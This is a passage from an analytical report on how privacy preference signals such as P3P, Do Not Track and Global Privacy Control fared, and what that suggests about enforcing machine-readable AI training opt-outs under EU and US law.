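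*Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) describes the adoption of these signals as a coordination problem, because users have to send a signal and companies have to act on it. Companies that profited from personal data had little incentive to act. AI developers are in much the same position when a website signals that its content may not be used for training.

### P3P

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002. A website using P3P declared its privacy policy in a form that software could read, and the browser compared the policy with the user's settings. For cookies, the small files that let a site or advertiser recognise a returning browser, the site could send a compact policy of three- and four-character codes.

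Internet Explorer was the only major browser that used P3P. By default, it blocked many advertisers' cookies if they came without a compact policy. Companies therefore had a good reason to send a policy but less reason to make it accurate, because the browser could not check it. By 2006, about 25% of popular websites and 11% of randomly chosen ones had adopted P3P.

In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected P3P compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. Some errors were probably accidental, but IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010) reports that many sites used a common loophole to get their cookies past Internet Explorer. The browser looked for codes that described unacceptable practices and ignored codes it didn't recognise, so it could accept a policy with no valid codes, such as Google's, which was an English sentence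 that began "This is not a P3P policy!"

P3P was fairly widely adopted, and a browser enforced it automatically, but users still learned little from it about what companies did with their data. Lorrie Faith Cranor, who had helped develop the standard, wrote in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013) that the discussion of newer privacy signals reminded her of the one in the 1990s.

### Do Not Track

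Do Not Track reversed the direction of the signal. The user's browser sent the header "DNT: 1" with each request, and the companies that received it were supposed to stop tracking that user. The researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a prototype for Firefox in 2009. Privacy groups had earlier proposed a public list of trackers for browsers to block, which would have been an access control. The header was simpler, but it worked only if the recipient complied.

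Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed a Do Not Track mechanism in December 2010. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari added the header within the next few months, and Chrome followed in November 2012. At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, promised that its members would honour browser signals by the end of the year.

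At that point, Do Not Track was at about the same stage as the shared AI training token in late 2026. It had a simple syntax, large companies had promised support within about a year, and a standards group was still working out the details.

The main difficulty was settling the details. W3C had set up a working group in 2011, but its members could not agree on what "tracking" meant. Advertisers were mostly willing to stop choosing ads based on a person's browsing history, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as measuring audiences. Privacy advocates wanted the collection itself to stop. The members also disagreed about how far the signal should restrict a company's use of data from its own website. Large platforms such as Google and Facebook could learn a great deal from such data without buying any from others.

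The Digital Advertising Alliance left the group in September 2013. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that the co-chair, Peter Swire, also left that month and doubted that the effort would succeed. The group eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts, but much of the industry that would have had to apply the definition had stopped taking part.

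Even then, companies could choose whether to adopt the group's rules. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) sets out practices "to which a server may claim adherence", so a company that never claimed adherence had not promised to follow them.

### The dispute over defaults

In mid-2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send "DNT: 1" by default. Advertisers objected that a setting chosen by a software company did not express a user's preference. The draft standard supported this objection, because it required the signal to reflect a deliberate choice. In October the Digital Advertising Alliance said its members did not have to honour signals that browser makers had set.

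A recipient can't tell from the line "DNT: 1" whether the user chose the setting or the browser turned it on by default. A company that ignored Internet Explorer's signals because they were on by default also ignored the people who would have chosen the setting anyway. Microsoft stopped enabling Do Not Track by default in 2015, but the advertisers had already left the W3C group.

The advertisers had a reasonable argument, because their promise in February had been about users' choices. They also had a strong financial motive, since a default could have turned a minority preference into a refusal by most users of a major browser. But the default doesn't explain why most companies also ignored the signal from browsers where users had to turn it on.

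State legislatures later settled the question largely as the advertisers had wanted. At least fifteen states let people use a universal signal to opt out of the sale of their data, according to a Congressional Research Service memo attached to Wyden (2026), a US senator's letter urging state officials to enforce privacy signals. These states' laws typically forbid turning the signal on by default and require an "affirmative, freely given, and unambiguous choice". The letter names Soghoian, now an adviser in the senator's office, as a contact.

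DuckDuckGo, which makes privacy-focused software, turns on Global Privacy Control by default in its apps. People who install these apps have arguably already chosen privacy, unlike people who use the browser that came with their computer. An online shop whose platform refuses AI training by default is more like someone using the preinstalled browser.

### Many senders and few recipients

Many people used Do Not Track. *The End of Do Not Track* mentions an estimate of around 20% of users in some markets, and in a 2018 DuckDuckGo survey about 23% of American adults said they had switched it on. By that year, all the major browsers had a setting for it, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018).

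Very few companies responded to the Do Not Track header. Twitter and Pinterest said they would honour it, but without an agreed standard, each decided for itself which kinds of tracking to stop. Twitter withdrew its support in 2017.

A 2013 California law only required websites that tracked people across other sites to state in their privacy policies how they responded to Do Not Track. A site could comply by writing that it did not respond. *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) examined the policies of companies covered by the state's later privacy law. Only 2.1% said they honoured Do Not Track, while 33.5% said they did not and the rest didn't specify. The disclosure requirement gave companies little reason to change their behaviour.

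W3C closed the working group in January 2019. The final version of its specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, gives insufficient deployment as a reason for not taking it further. The University of Oxford (2020) notes that Apple removed the setting from Safari in February 2019. The same page explains that trackers could combine the setting with other details of a browser to recognise the person using it, so asking not to be tracked could make tracking slightly easier.

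While Do Not Track declined, the Transparency and Consent Framework spread through the advertising industry. Advertising companies created this standard format for recording and passing on users' choices because European law requires consent for much online tracking. Hils and colleagues found that the framework had become the dominant privacy signal by February 2021, when fewer than ten sites supported Global Privacy Control.

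Advertisers had more reason to read this signal than Do Not Track, because without a record of consent they might have no legal basis for using the data. Like the consent signal, the shared AI training token comes from the companies that will receive it, but a developer loses nothing if it finds no refusal, just as an advertiser lost nothing if it received no Do Not Track header.

### A Berlin court revives the header

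In August 2023, more than four years after W3C closed the group, the Regional Court of Berlin found that a Do Not Track signal can be an objection to data processing under European data protection law. The federation of German consumer organisations had sued LinkedIn, which told users that it did not respond to the signal. The court prohibited that statement as misleading, reasoning that the law lets people object by automated means.

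The header had not changed, and the companies had still not agreed on what it required, but the court based its meaning on an existing right. LinkedIn therefore could not dismiss the signal merely because the industry had never adopted the standard. Its owner, Microsoft, had once turned the same signal on by default.

The ruling came from a first-instance court and concerned LinkedIn's statement, not measurements of how its trackers behaved. It did not bring Do Not Track back into general use. Because it rests on a person's right to object to the use of personal data, it does not establish that a publisher's robots.txt file has legal force. But it shows that a company can't safely assume a signal has no legal effect just because technical bodies have abandoned it.

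### Global Privacy Control

A group of researchers, publishers and privacy companies launched Global Privacy Control (GPC) in 2020. The browser sends "Sec-GPC: 1" with each request and makes the same setting available to code on the page. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) describes the signal as a single bit, like a Do Not Track refusal. GPC differs in that its designers tied the bit to rights that already existed under privacy law.

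The most important of these laws is the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets residents refuse the sale of their personal information or its sharing for cross-site advertising. It generally covers businesses above size thresholds, such as yearly revenue of about $25 million. California's attorney general endorsed GPC in January 2021, and state regulations now require a covered business to treat a qualifying signal "as a valid request to opt-out".

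This gives GPC a clearer meaning than Do Not Track had, partly because GPC covers less. A shop can still choose the advertisements on its own site based on what a visitor does there. It can also pass data to a service provider if the contract bars the provider from using the data for its own purposes. The legislature and a regulator decided most of these exceptions for GPC, whereas Do Not Track's designers had tried to settle such exceptions by consensus among companies with opposing interests.

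The regulation also addresses several problems that affect AI usage signals. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) gives the example of Noelle, who has an account with an online shop and visits it with the signal switched on. Because she is logged in, the shop must apply her refusal to her browser, her account and offline sales of her data. If a logged-in customer later uses a device that doesn't send the signal, the shop must not treat the missing signal as consent. The shop must also display whether it has processed the request.

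Different signals can still conflict. In *Conflicting Privacy Preference Signals in the Wild*, Hils, Woods and Böhme (2021) show a single request that contains both a cookie recording the user's choices under the European framework and a GPC refusal, and ask which should take precedence. In California, when a signal conflicts with a setting on a particular site, the business must process the refusal but may ask the user to reconsider.

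### Enforcement since 2022

California's first GPC case was against the cosmetics chain Sephora in August 2022. Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*, list it with four later cases, and the state has since added more. The penalties below often cover other violations too:

| Date | Company | Amount |
|---|---|---|
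| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million |
| July 2025 | Healthline, a health information site | $1.55 million |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply, a rural retailer | $1.35 million |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million |
| March 2026 | PlayOn Sports, a ticketing and media company | $1.1 million |
| November 2026 | Polaris, a vehicle maker | $910,986 |
| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million |

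These seven penalties total about $10.4 million over four years, which is not much for companies of this size. Nearly three years passed between the first case and the second, so for much of that time a company might reasonably have thought a penalty was unlikely.

The conditions attached to a decision may matter more than the payment. Every quarter, Hertz must inventory its tracking technologies, review new ones before adding them, and test whether opt-outs work on different browsers and mobile devices, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). It must also report how many opt-out requests came from signals. Conditions can also remove the revenue from a violation, whatever the size of the fine. In a separate decision, the agency ordered the clothing retailer Filson to stop selling Californians' device data to advertising companies,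 or sharing it with them, until it could certify compliance.

Investigators don't need a company's cooperation to find many of these problems. CalPrivacy observed that the "Decline All" button on Polaris's site triggered a Meta tracking pixel, an invisible image that notifies another company of a visit (De La Torre, 2026, *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*). As a result, Minnesota also brought its first case under its own privacy law.

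From January 2027, another California law will require browsers to offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal. Firefox and Brave already have a GPC setting, but Chrome and Edge users have needed an extension. Many more people may therefore send the signal, although they will still have to switch it on.

On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would name GPC and require businesses to honour signals before loading trackers used to sell or share data. The timing matters because a site's consent software may load after an advertiser's code has collected information, as Christo Wilson explained in the session that Zimmeck and colleagues presented to the agency. A GPC signal is available from the first request, so a site has no technical need to wait before honouring it.

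### How many websites comply

*Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of California's amended privacy law, which took effect at the start of 2023. It reports that, among the 25,000 most popular websites, the number observed to honour GPC rose from 235 in November 2022 to 715 in January 2023, and reached 814 that November. The signal did not change during this period, so the new legal obligations probably caused most of the jump. Sephora's penalty a few months earlier may also have contributed.

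Those 814 sites were about 3% of the sample, but this is not a compliance rate because the researchers could detect an opt-out only on sites that published a standard privacy string, a short code recording the user's choice. Most sites did not publish one. Some sites that removed their manual opt-out links after the law changed offered no replacement.

Later studies focused on sites that publish such codes. In December 2023, 44% of sites with evidence of selling or sharing data opted users out through every code they used, according to *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The figure was 43% in February 2024 and 45% that April. For *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 popular sites from California addresses in late 2025. With GPC on, 46.6% of sites using an older code set it to opt-out, as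 did 47.2% of those using a newer one.

A little under half of these sites recorded the refusal, with no clear improvement over two years, though the samples and definitions differ. Most of the enforcement cases came after Aziz and Wilson's GPC crawl in August 2025, so these results can't show whether the recent penalties have worked.

A recorded refusal also doesn't always reach the advertisers. Aziz and Wilson found that 82.7% of the advertisers in their baseline crawl were never sent either code. Whichever opt-out method they tried, only 5% to 7% of publishers stopped loading tracking pixels completely, although most loaded fewer. Some of the remaining pixels may have been legal under service-provider contracts, which outsiders can't see. Still, websites often didn't pass the refusal on to the next company, and an AI usage signal can be lost in a similar way when a developer gets a page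 from an archive.

Large companies did not necessarily do better. In spring 2026 the auditing company webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites with GPC switched on. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) reports that Google still tracked users in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google said the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said some of its cookies were necessary for operations. A cookie alone doesn't prove that a company sold or shared data. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that webXray markets its tool to litigators looking for privacy violations, so it has an interest in finding them.

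Some websites honour GPC only from visitors who appear to be in a state that requires it. Wyden objects that location databases are often wrong and that Californians keep their rights when they travel. Some providers of consent software, including Osano and Usercentrics, told Wyden's office that they honour GPC from everyone. Websites may also display a notice when they accept a signal but not when they reject one, so users have to infer the rejection. OneTrust, the most common provider in Aziz and Wilson's sample, plans to notify users of a rejection.

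### Separating the law from the signal

Dawoud and colleagues tested Do Not Track and GPC on the same websites in mid-2025, which makes theirs the most useful comparison of the two. They counted targeting cookies, which companies use mainly for advertising, and identified those that outside companies' code had set. The table shows how far the number of these third-party targeting cookies fell under each browser setting:

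| Websites | Do Not Track | Blocking third-party cookies | GPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by California's law | 8% | 1% | 41% |
| Not covered | 23% | 20% | 34% |

GPC reduced these cookies by 33 percentage points more than Do Not Track did on covered sites, and by 11 points more on other sites. A legal duty would produce this pattern, but covered companies also differ from the others in size and in how they make money. The 34% reduction on sites with no duty probably comes partly from shared software, since a provider may apply the same settings for all its customers.

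Dawoud and colleagues also conclude that many websites still respect Do Not Track, because turning it on reduced the total number of cookies by 37%. That conclusion seems too generous, because blocking third-party cookies in the browser reduced the total by 33%, even though only 4.3% of cookies belonged to another domain and could be blocked directly. Something other than these settings, perhaps variation between visits, probably accounts for much of both reductions.

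They also report that 39% of covered sites that claimed to honour GPC did not reduce their targeting cookies at all. But this percentage is based on only the 110 sites that still set such cookies with GPC on, so it leaves out any site that stopped completely. Among all 151 covered sites that made the claim and had cookie data, the share is 28%, which still leaves many sites whose policies don't match what their pages do.

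Four things changed between Do Not Track and GPC. Companies became legally required to obey the signal, the law defined what obeying it meant, regulators could test websites from outside, and violations brought penalties. These changes came close together, so the data can't separate their effects. The 2013 disclosure law shows that a legal requirement achieves little if it doesn't require companies to obey the signal. The jump in January 2023 suggests that the legal duty and its definition had an effect before regular penalties began, but compliance rates since then show that the duty and definition were not enough on their own.

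### From trackers to training

Regulators would find AI training harder to test than tracking. Anyone who opens a website with GPC on can watch the browser contact an advertiser. A similar test works for an AI company's crawler, but outsiders can't see whether the company trains on a page it already holds. Tracking is only partly visible too, since outsiders can't see a sale of data between two companies' servers. Browser tests provide evidence of collection, but a regulator may need a company's records and contracts to establish what happened to the data afterwards.

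Signals to AI developers would be easier to enforce than web privacy signals in one respect, because fewer companies receive them. Aziz and Wilson's browser contacted more than 1,200 advertisers' domains, and each of the thousands of publishers had to pass the refusal on correctly. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and a regulator could examine all of them. But webXray's results for Google, Meta and Microsoft suggest that large, easily identified companies don't necessarily comply. Smaller developers and data sellers would also be harder to find.

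Users can also block trackers without anyone's cooperation. In Dawoud and colleagues' tests, a blocking extension removed 87% of third-party targeting cookies on covered sites, more than twice as many as GPC. A publisher can likewise block crawlers from its own site, but not from copies of its articles on other sites. Violations are also harder to reverse in AI training. A company that starts honouring GPC can stop sharing a user's data from the next visit, but a model trained on an article retains what it learned unless the developer retrains or alters it.

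However, AI developers may have less to lose by complying than advertisers, who feared that Do Not Track would reduce their income from every user who sent it. The Swiss experiments with small models suggest that a developer loses little by respecting refusals, except in specialised subjects. That loss could grow if many more sites refused, just as Microsoft's default raised the potential cost of Do Not Track to advertisers.

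California's treatment of Noelle's account may be the most useful part of the comparison. Her browser sends the refusal from one device, but the shop must also apply it to other data it knows is hers. The Harbour Gazette's refusal is a line in a file at one address. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that received it would have to apply it to any copy of the article it recognised, including the one on the regional portal.

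## Whether courts and regulators treat a signal as binding

In the European Union, a machine-readable refusal removes the legal permission that commercial developers rely on to copy works for AI training. In the United States, the same refusal has almost no legal force of its own. In Britain, a competition regulator has required one company, Google, to give publishers a way to refuse. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have penalised a developer for ignoring a training signal.

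### How a signal becomes a reservation of rights

Developers copy works when they download, store and process them for training, and European copyright law normally reserves copying for the rightholder. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive makes an exception that lets anyone copy "lawfully accessible" works for text and data mining without asking or paying. The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data" to generate information such as patterns and correlations (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

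Article 4(3) attaches a condition. The exception applies only if the rightholder has not expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content that is publicly available online. A valid reservation therefore works in three steps:

1. The rightholder publishes a refusal that meets the condition.
2. The exception no longer covers copying that work for mining, so a developer needs a licence.
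3. If the developer copies the work without one, the rightholder can sue for infringement and seek an injunction and damages.

The signal removes a defence but doesn't create a new offence. The rightholder still has to go to court and show that the developer copied the work.

Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural institutions, and rightholders can't opt out of it. A university with lawful access to a newspaper's site can therefore mine it for research even if the newspaper has reserved its rights. A company that later downloads the university's dataset to train a commercial product makes its own copies, and would normally need Article 4 to cover them.

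### What the AI Act adds

Copyright is territorial, so if a developer downloads and processes European articles entirely on American servers, a European court may have no infringement to rule on. The EU's AI Act addresses this problem by regulating the sale of the model. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting Article 4(3) reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties by themselves, so a provider could contest how far the obligation reaches.

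Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using the Commission's template.

Both duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duties during the first year. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

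That date seemed less certain for a while, because the EU was amending the Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the amendments final approval at the end of June. The delays in the Commission's original proposal mainly concerned high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and did not change the date for enforcement against model providers. The enforcement powers therefore seem to have taken effect as planned. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine under Article 53 in the four months since.

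### The Code of Practice

Providers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Its copyright chapter contains five measures. Signatories commit to:

- keep a copyright policy and put it into practice;
- crawl only lawfully accessible content, which means not circumventing paywalls and excluding sites that authorities recognise as persistent infringers;
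- identify and respect reservations of rights when crawling;
- reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works;
- name a contact for rightholders and deal with their complaints.

Following robots.txt had been a courtesy, but under the third measure signatories promise to use crawlers that read and follow it, as Koster's standard describes. They also promise to follow other machine-readable protocols if a European or international standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable and rightholders use them widely. TDMRep, the protocol written with Article 4(3) in mind, would have trouble meeting the second condition because hardly any sites use it.

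By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code, along with many smaller companies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which doesn't cover copyright. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta and xAI still have to comply with Article 53, but they have to demonstrate their compliance to the AI Office in some other way.

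The third measure covers crawling by the signatory or on its behalf. Under an earlier draft, signatories would also have sought information about datasets that other organisations had crawled, but the final version dropped this. A signatory can therefore comply with the measure and still train on a copy that it downloaded from Common Crawl. The measure requires collection compliance, while Article 53(1)(c), which refers to reservations in general, could be read as requiring training compliance too. The AI Office has not publicly settled which reading it will enforce.

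### A list that has not appeared

Developers and publishers complain that they can't tell which signals are binding. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on a list of protocols that providers under the Code would be expected to recognise. A year later it does not appear to have published a final list.

Technology companies have lobbied against a long official list of opt-out protocols. In September 2026, Wham (2026) warned in *Copyright & AI* that the Commission could make AI development harder and more expensive by mandating ineffective opt-outs, and urged it to support international standards instead. The article appeared on a site run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. These companies have an interest in having few formats to check, but the warning has some technical merit, because a protocol that hardly anyone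 reads does little for a rightholder even if it is on an official list.

Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission's copyright consultation in October, lists "No agreed standard" and a lack of respect for existing tools such as robots.txt among the problems with Article 4. A list of agreed standards would help a developer that wants to comply but can't interpret ten competing formats, though it would do nothing about a developer that understands robots.txt and ignores it.

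### What software can read

Judges have had to decide what "machine-readable" means without a list of accepted signals, and they have disagreed. In the leading case, the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit association behind the LAION-5B list of image links, for copyright infringement. LAION had downloaded a preview of one of his pictures to check that it matched its caption. Kneschke sold his pictures through an agency whose website terms prohibited automated programs from downloading or scraping its content.

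The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 because it considered LAION's work scientific research, which rightholders can't opt out of. The judges nevertheless commented on the agency's terms, and were inclined to think that a refusal in ordinary prose could be machine-readable because modern AI can understand prose. On this view, it would be inconsistent for companies to sell software that understands contracts while claiming that their crawlers can't read them. The judges also pointed to the phrase "state-of-the-art technologies" in the AI Act.

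The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and took a stricter view of the terms. It found that Kneschke had not shown that software could have detected and acted on such a refusal in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. The general mining exception therefore protected LAION, as did the research exception. Under this reasoning, the validity of a refusal depends on when the copying takes place, so wording that was too obscure for a crawler in 2021 might be valid against copying in 2026.

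Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026). Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision. The court could decide what "machine-readable" means, refer that question to the EU's Court of Justice, or leave it open by relying on the research exception alone. The case concerns copying to assemble a dataset, and nobody has accused LAION of training a model on Kneschke's picture.

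In October 2024, an Amsterdam court decided a case about robots.txt. DPG Media and other Dutch news publishers had sued HowardsHome, a company that scans news sites and alerts its customers to relevant articles. HowardsHome relied on the mining exception, and the publishers replied that they had reserved their rights. The court found that they hadn't done so effectively against HowardsHome, because their robots.txt files refused only certain AI crawlers, such as GPTBot and CCBot.

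According to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*, the Hamburg and Amsterdam decisions reflect two ideas of law, with Hamburg treating a reservation as a declaration to people and Amsterdam treating it as a protocol for machines. The Hamburg appeal has since narrowed that contrast by moving German case law towards the protocol view. The contrast is also a little too neat, because a crawler could easily read the Dutch refusals. Their main weakness was that they were addressed to others, so a crawler could treat them as not applying to it.

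The Amsterdam reasoning would weaken many existing refusals. A site that names only one company's crawlers has probably reserved its rights only against that company. Even if a site lists many crawlers, a new developer can argue that the refusal doesn't apply to it until the site owner adds its crawler. The shared training token avoids this problem because it names a use, but it covers only AI training, so it would not have stopped HowardsHome's news alerts.

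According to Mondaq, the Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale scraping and indexing as text and data mining under Article 4. If other courts agree, a developer needs that article's exception as soon as it collects a page, and can't argue that a reservation matters only once training begins.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The Court of Justice, which has the final word on EU law, received its first case about generative AI from another Hungarian court in April 2025. The plaintiff, Like Company, runs several news portals and is suing Google over the use of its articles in Gemini. It relies on press publishers' right over the online use of their publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

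Its main example is a story from July 2023 about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). When a user later asked Gemini for a summary, the chatbot mentioned a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide, and critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt. None of these details was in the article. The answer is poor evidence that Google trained Gemini on the story, and it shows how little evidence a publisher may have when it suspects that a developer has trained on its work.

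In an opinion delivered on 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended that the judges decline to answer the two questions about training. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), his reasons were that there is no evidence that Google used the company's articles for training, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only use the publishers' right covers.

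Szpunar answered the questions anyway, for completeness, and advised that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works, with two limits. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises them. A developer needs lawful access, so it may not collect from obvious pirate sites or circumvent technical protection. It must also respect machine-readable reservations. He named robots.txt as a usual way to make a reservation and expressly included Google-Extended. In his view, website terms could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

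This is the strongest endorsement robots.txt has received at this level. It would mean that an ordinary text file can determine whether a company has infringed copyright. Szpunar's position on terms also fits the Hamburg appeal better than it first appears to, because both depend on what software can do, and software can do much more in 2026 than in 2021.

Advocate General Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have begun deliberating but haven't announced a date for judgment. Cornelißen notes that the court often follows its Advocates General. If it follows Szpunar here, it would hold the questions about training inadmissible and not rule on them. His remarks on robots.txt would then be only persuasive, and a national court could reject them. Szpunar calls some of his views on the hypothetical questions provisional.

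The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had asked the court to be cautious for a similar reason. It considers the case "factually murky" and worries that the dispute could have broad consequences even though nobody has established what Google did.

Szpunar was more favorable to publishers on live answers. He said a chatbot that retrieves an article may infringe if it circumvented a paywall or a block on scraping, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. He also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open to everyone implicitly license them to chatbots. Accepting that argument would have let Google treat the silence of the many site owners who have never set a signal as consent to this use.

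Szpunar pointed to the AI Act's training summaries as a way for rightholders to check whether a developer had respected their reservation. This is the weakest part of his reasoning, because the summaries are not detailed enough for most small publishers to find their own articles in them.

Schrepel (2026) makes a broader objection in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with a company like Google, and he observes that no competition authority has found this. A right to refuse helps a publisher negotiate only if the publisher can realistically use it, and publishers who depend on Google for their readers often can't.

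### One reservation and several copies

Article 4(3) refers to rightholders reserving the use of "works", while robots.txt applies to web addresses. This difference would matter to the Harbour Gazette if it were based in the EU and owned the copyright in its ferry article, and a developer trained on the two copies that the Gazette's refusal missed: the regional portal's reprint and the earlier archived capture.

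The Gazette can argue from the wording that it has reserved the use of the article, including every copy. The developer can answer that the law requires machine-readable means so that software can find the reservation, and that its software found none at the portal. Both arguments are reasonable, but the developer's is weaker if it had already matched the copies during deduplication than if it had no means of recognising the article. The Gazette's syndication agreement may complicate the dispute, because it might allow the portal to license the text to others.

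The archive copied the page before the Gazette reserved its rights, and Article 4 allows people to keep such copies for as long as mining requires. But the developer makes new copies when it downloads and processes the archive in 2026, after the Gazette has reserved them. A court could test each new copy against the reservations in force that day, which would make the Swiss developers' retroactive filtering for Apertus look more like legal caution than generosity. None of the decisions described here settles either point.

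Who made the reservation also matters legally. Kneschke relied on terms written by his agency, which had a contract with him. It is less clear that a refusal counts when a platform sets it by default, as on many Czech online shops. Lawenda uses the rightholder's informed choice as the benchmark for a reservation. If courts applied this benchmark strictly, developers could disregard most Czech refusals, but they would need a way to identify the ones that owners had chosen, and robots.txt doesn't record that.

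### A sign on the lawn

American publishers have tried to give robots.txt legal force through a law against breaking digital locks. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if, in its ordinary operation, it requires information (such as a password), a process or a treatment to be applied with the copyright owner's authority to gain access.

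Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and IGN, sued OpenAI in April 2025 for training on its articles without permission. It claimed, among other things, that OpenAI had violated section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act because its crawler ignored robots.txt. Such a claim is attractive partly because the law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proof of loss. If every forbidden fetch counted as a separate act, the operator of a crawler that took 100,000 pages could owe between $20 million and $250 million.

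Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which doesn't effectively control access to the lawn. The comparison fits Koster's standard, which doesn't treat robots.txt rules as access control.

Under section 1201, whether a measure is effective depends on what it requires of the person seeking access, and robots.txt requires nothing. Ziff Davis might have argued that robots.txt is effective in practice because nearly all reputable crawlers obey it, but that wouldn't meet this test. The decision comes from one trial court and doesn't bind others, though it would be surprising if many disagreed. It left Ziff Davis's ordinary copyright infringement claims in place.

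The dismissal gives publishers a practical reason to add real barriers, such as a login, a check that the visitor is human, or a network block. These have a much better chance of qualifying under section 1201. Under European law, Szpunar also treats circumventing a paywall as unlawful access, but he recognises a plain refusal in robots.txt as a reservation with legal effect.

### Why fair use doesn't depend on permission

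Developers' main defence in American copyright cases is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Whether the owner objected is not one of them. The Supreme Court explained in Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994) that a fair use needs no permission, so being refused permission doesn't count against it. The makers of the rap parody in that case had asked for a licence and been turned down.

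An opt-out therefore can't turn training that is fair use into infringement. The judge in Bartz v. Anthropic did not need to ask whether any author had objected before finding that training on their books was fair use. This is nearly the reverse of the European rule, under which training is lawful until the rightholder objects.

A signal might still have a limited effect on an American case. A publisher that refuses crawlers and sells licences to AI companies has better evidence that a licensing market exists. That could help it on the fourth fair use factor, although judges have disagreed about whether lost training fees count. If the fair use defence fails, a developer that copied despite a clear refusal may also look like a wilful infringer, which would raise the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. The signal would then affect only the size of the award, because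 the court would already have found infringement on other grounds.

American courts have sometimes treated a site owner's failure to set a signal as permission to copy. In Field v. Google (2006), a writer sued over copies of his pages that Google kept and displayed. The court found that he had implicitly licensed the copying because he knew a "noarchive" tag would prevent it and chose not to use one. In a 2013 case, the Associated Press defeated the same argument from Meltwater, a news-monitoring company that said publishers who didn't use robots.txt had consented to its scraping. The Field decision depended largely on the fact that the writer had set out to create a lawsuit, so it is a poor guide to how courts would treat an ordinary site owner who has never heard of the tag. Still, it gives American publishers a reason to set a signal, even if nobody has to obey it.

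### Reddit's claims

Reddit can't easily sue for copyright infringement, because its users own what they write and only license it to Reddit. In June 2025 it instead sued Anthropic in a California state court for breach of contract, trespass to its servers, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic had said they were blocked. Anthropic disputes the claims.

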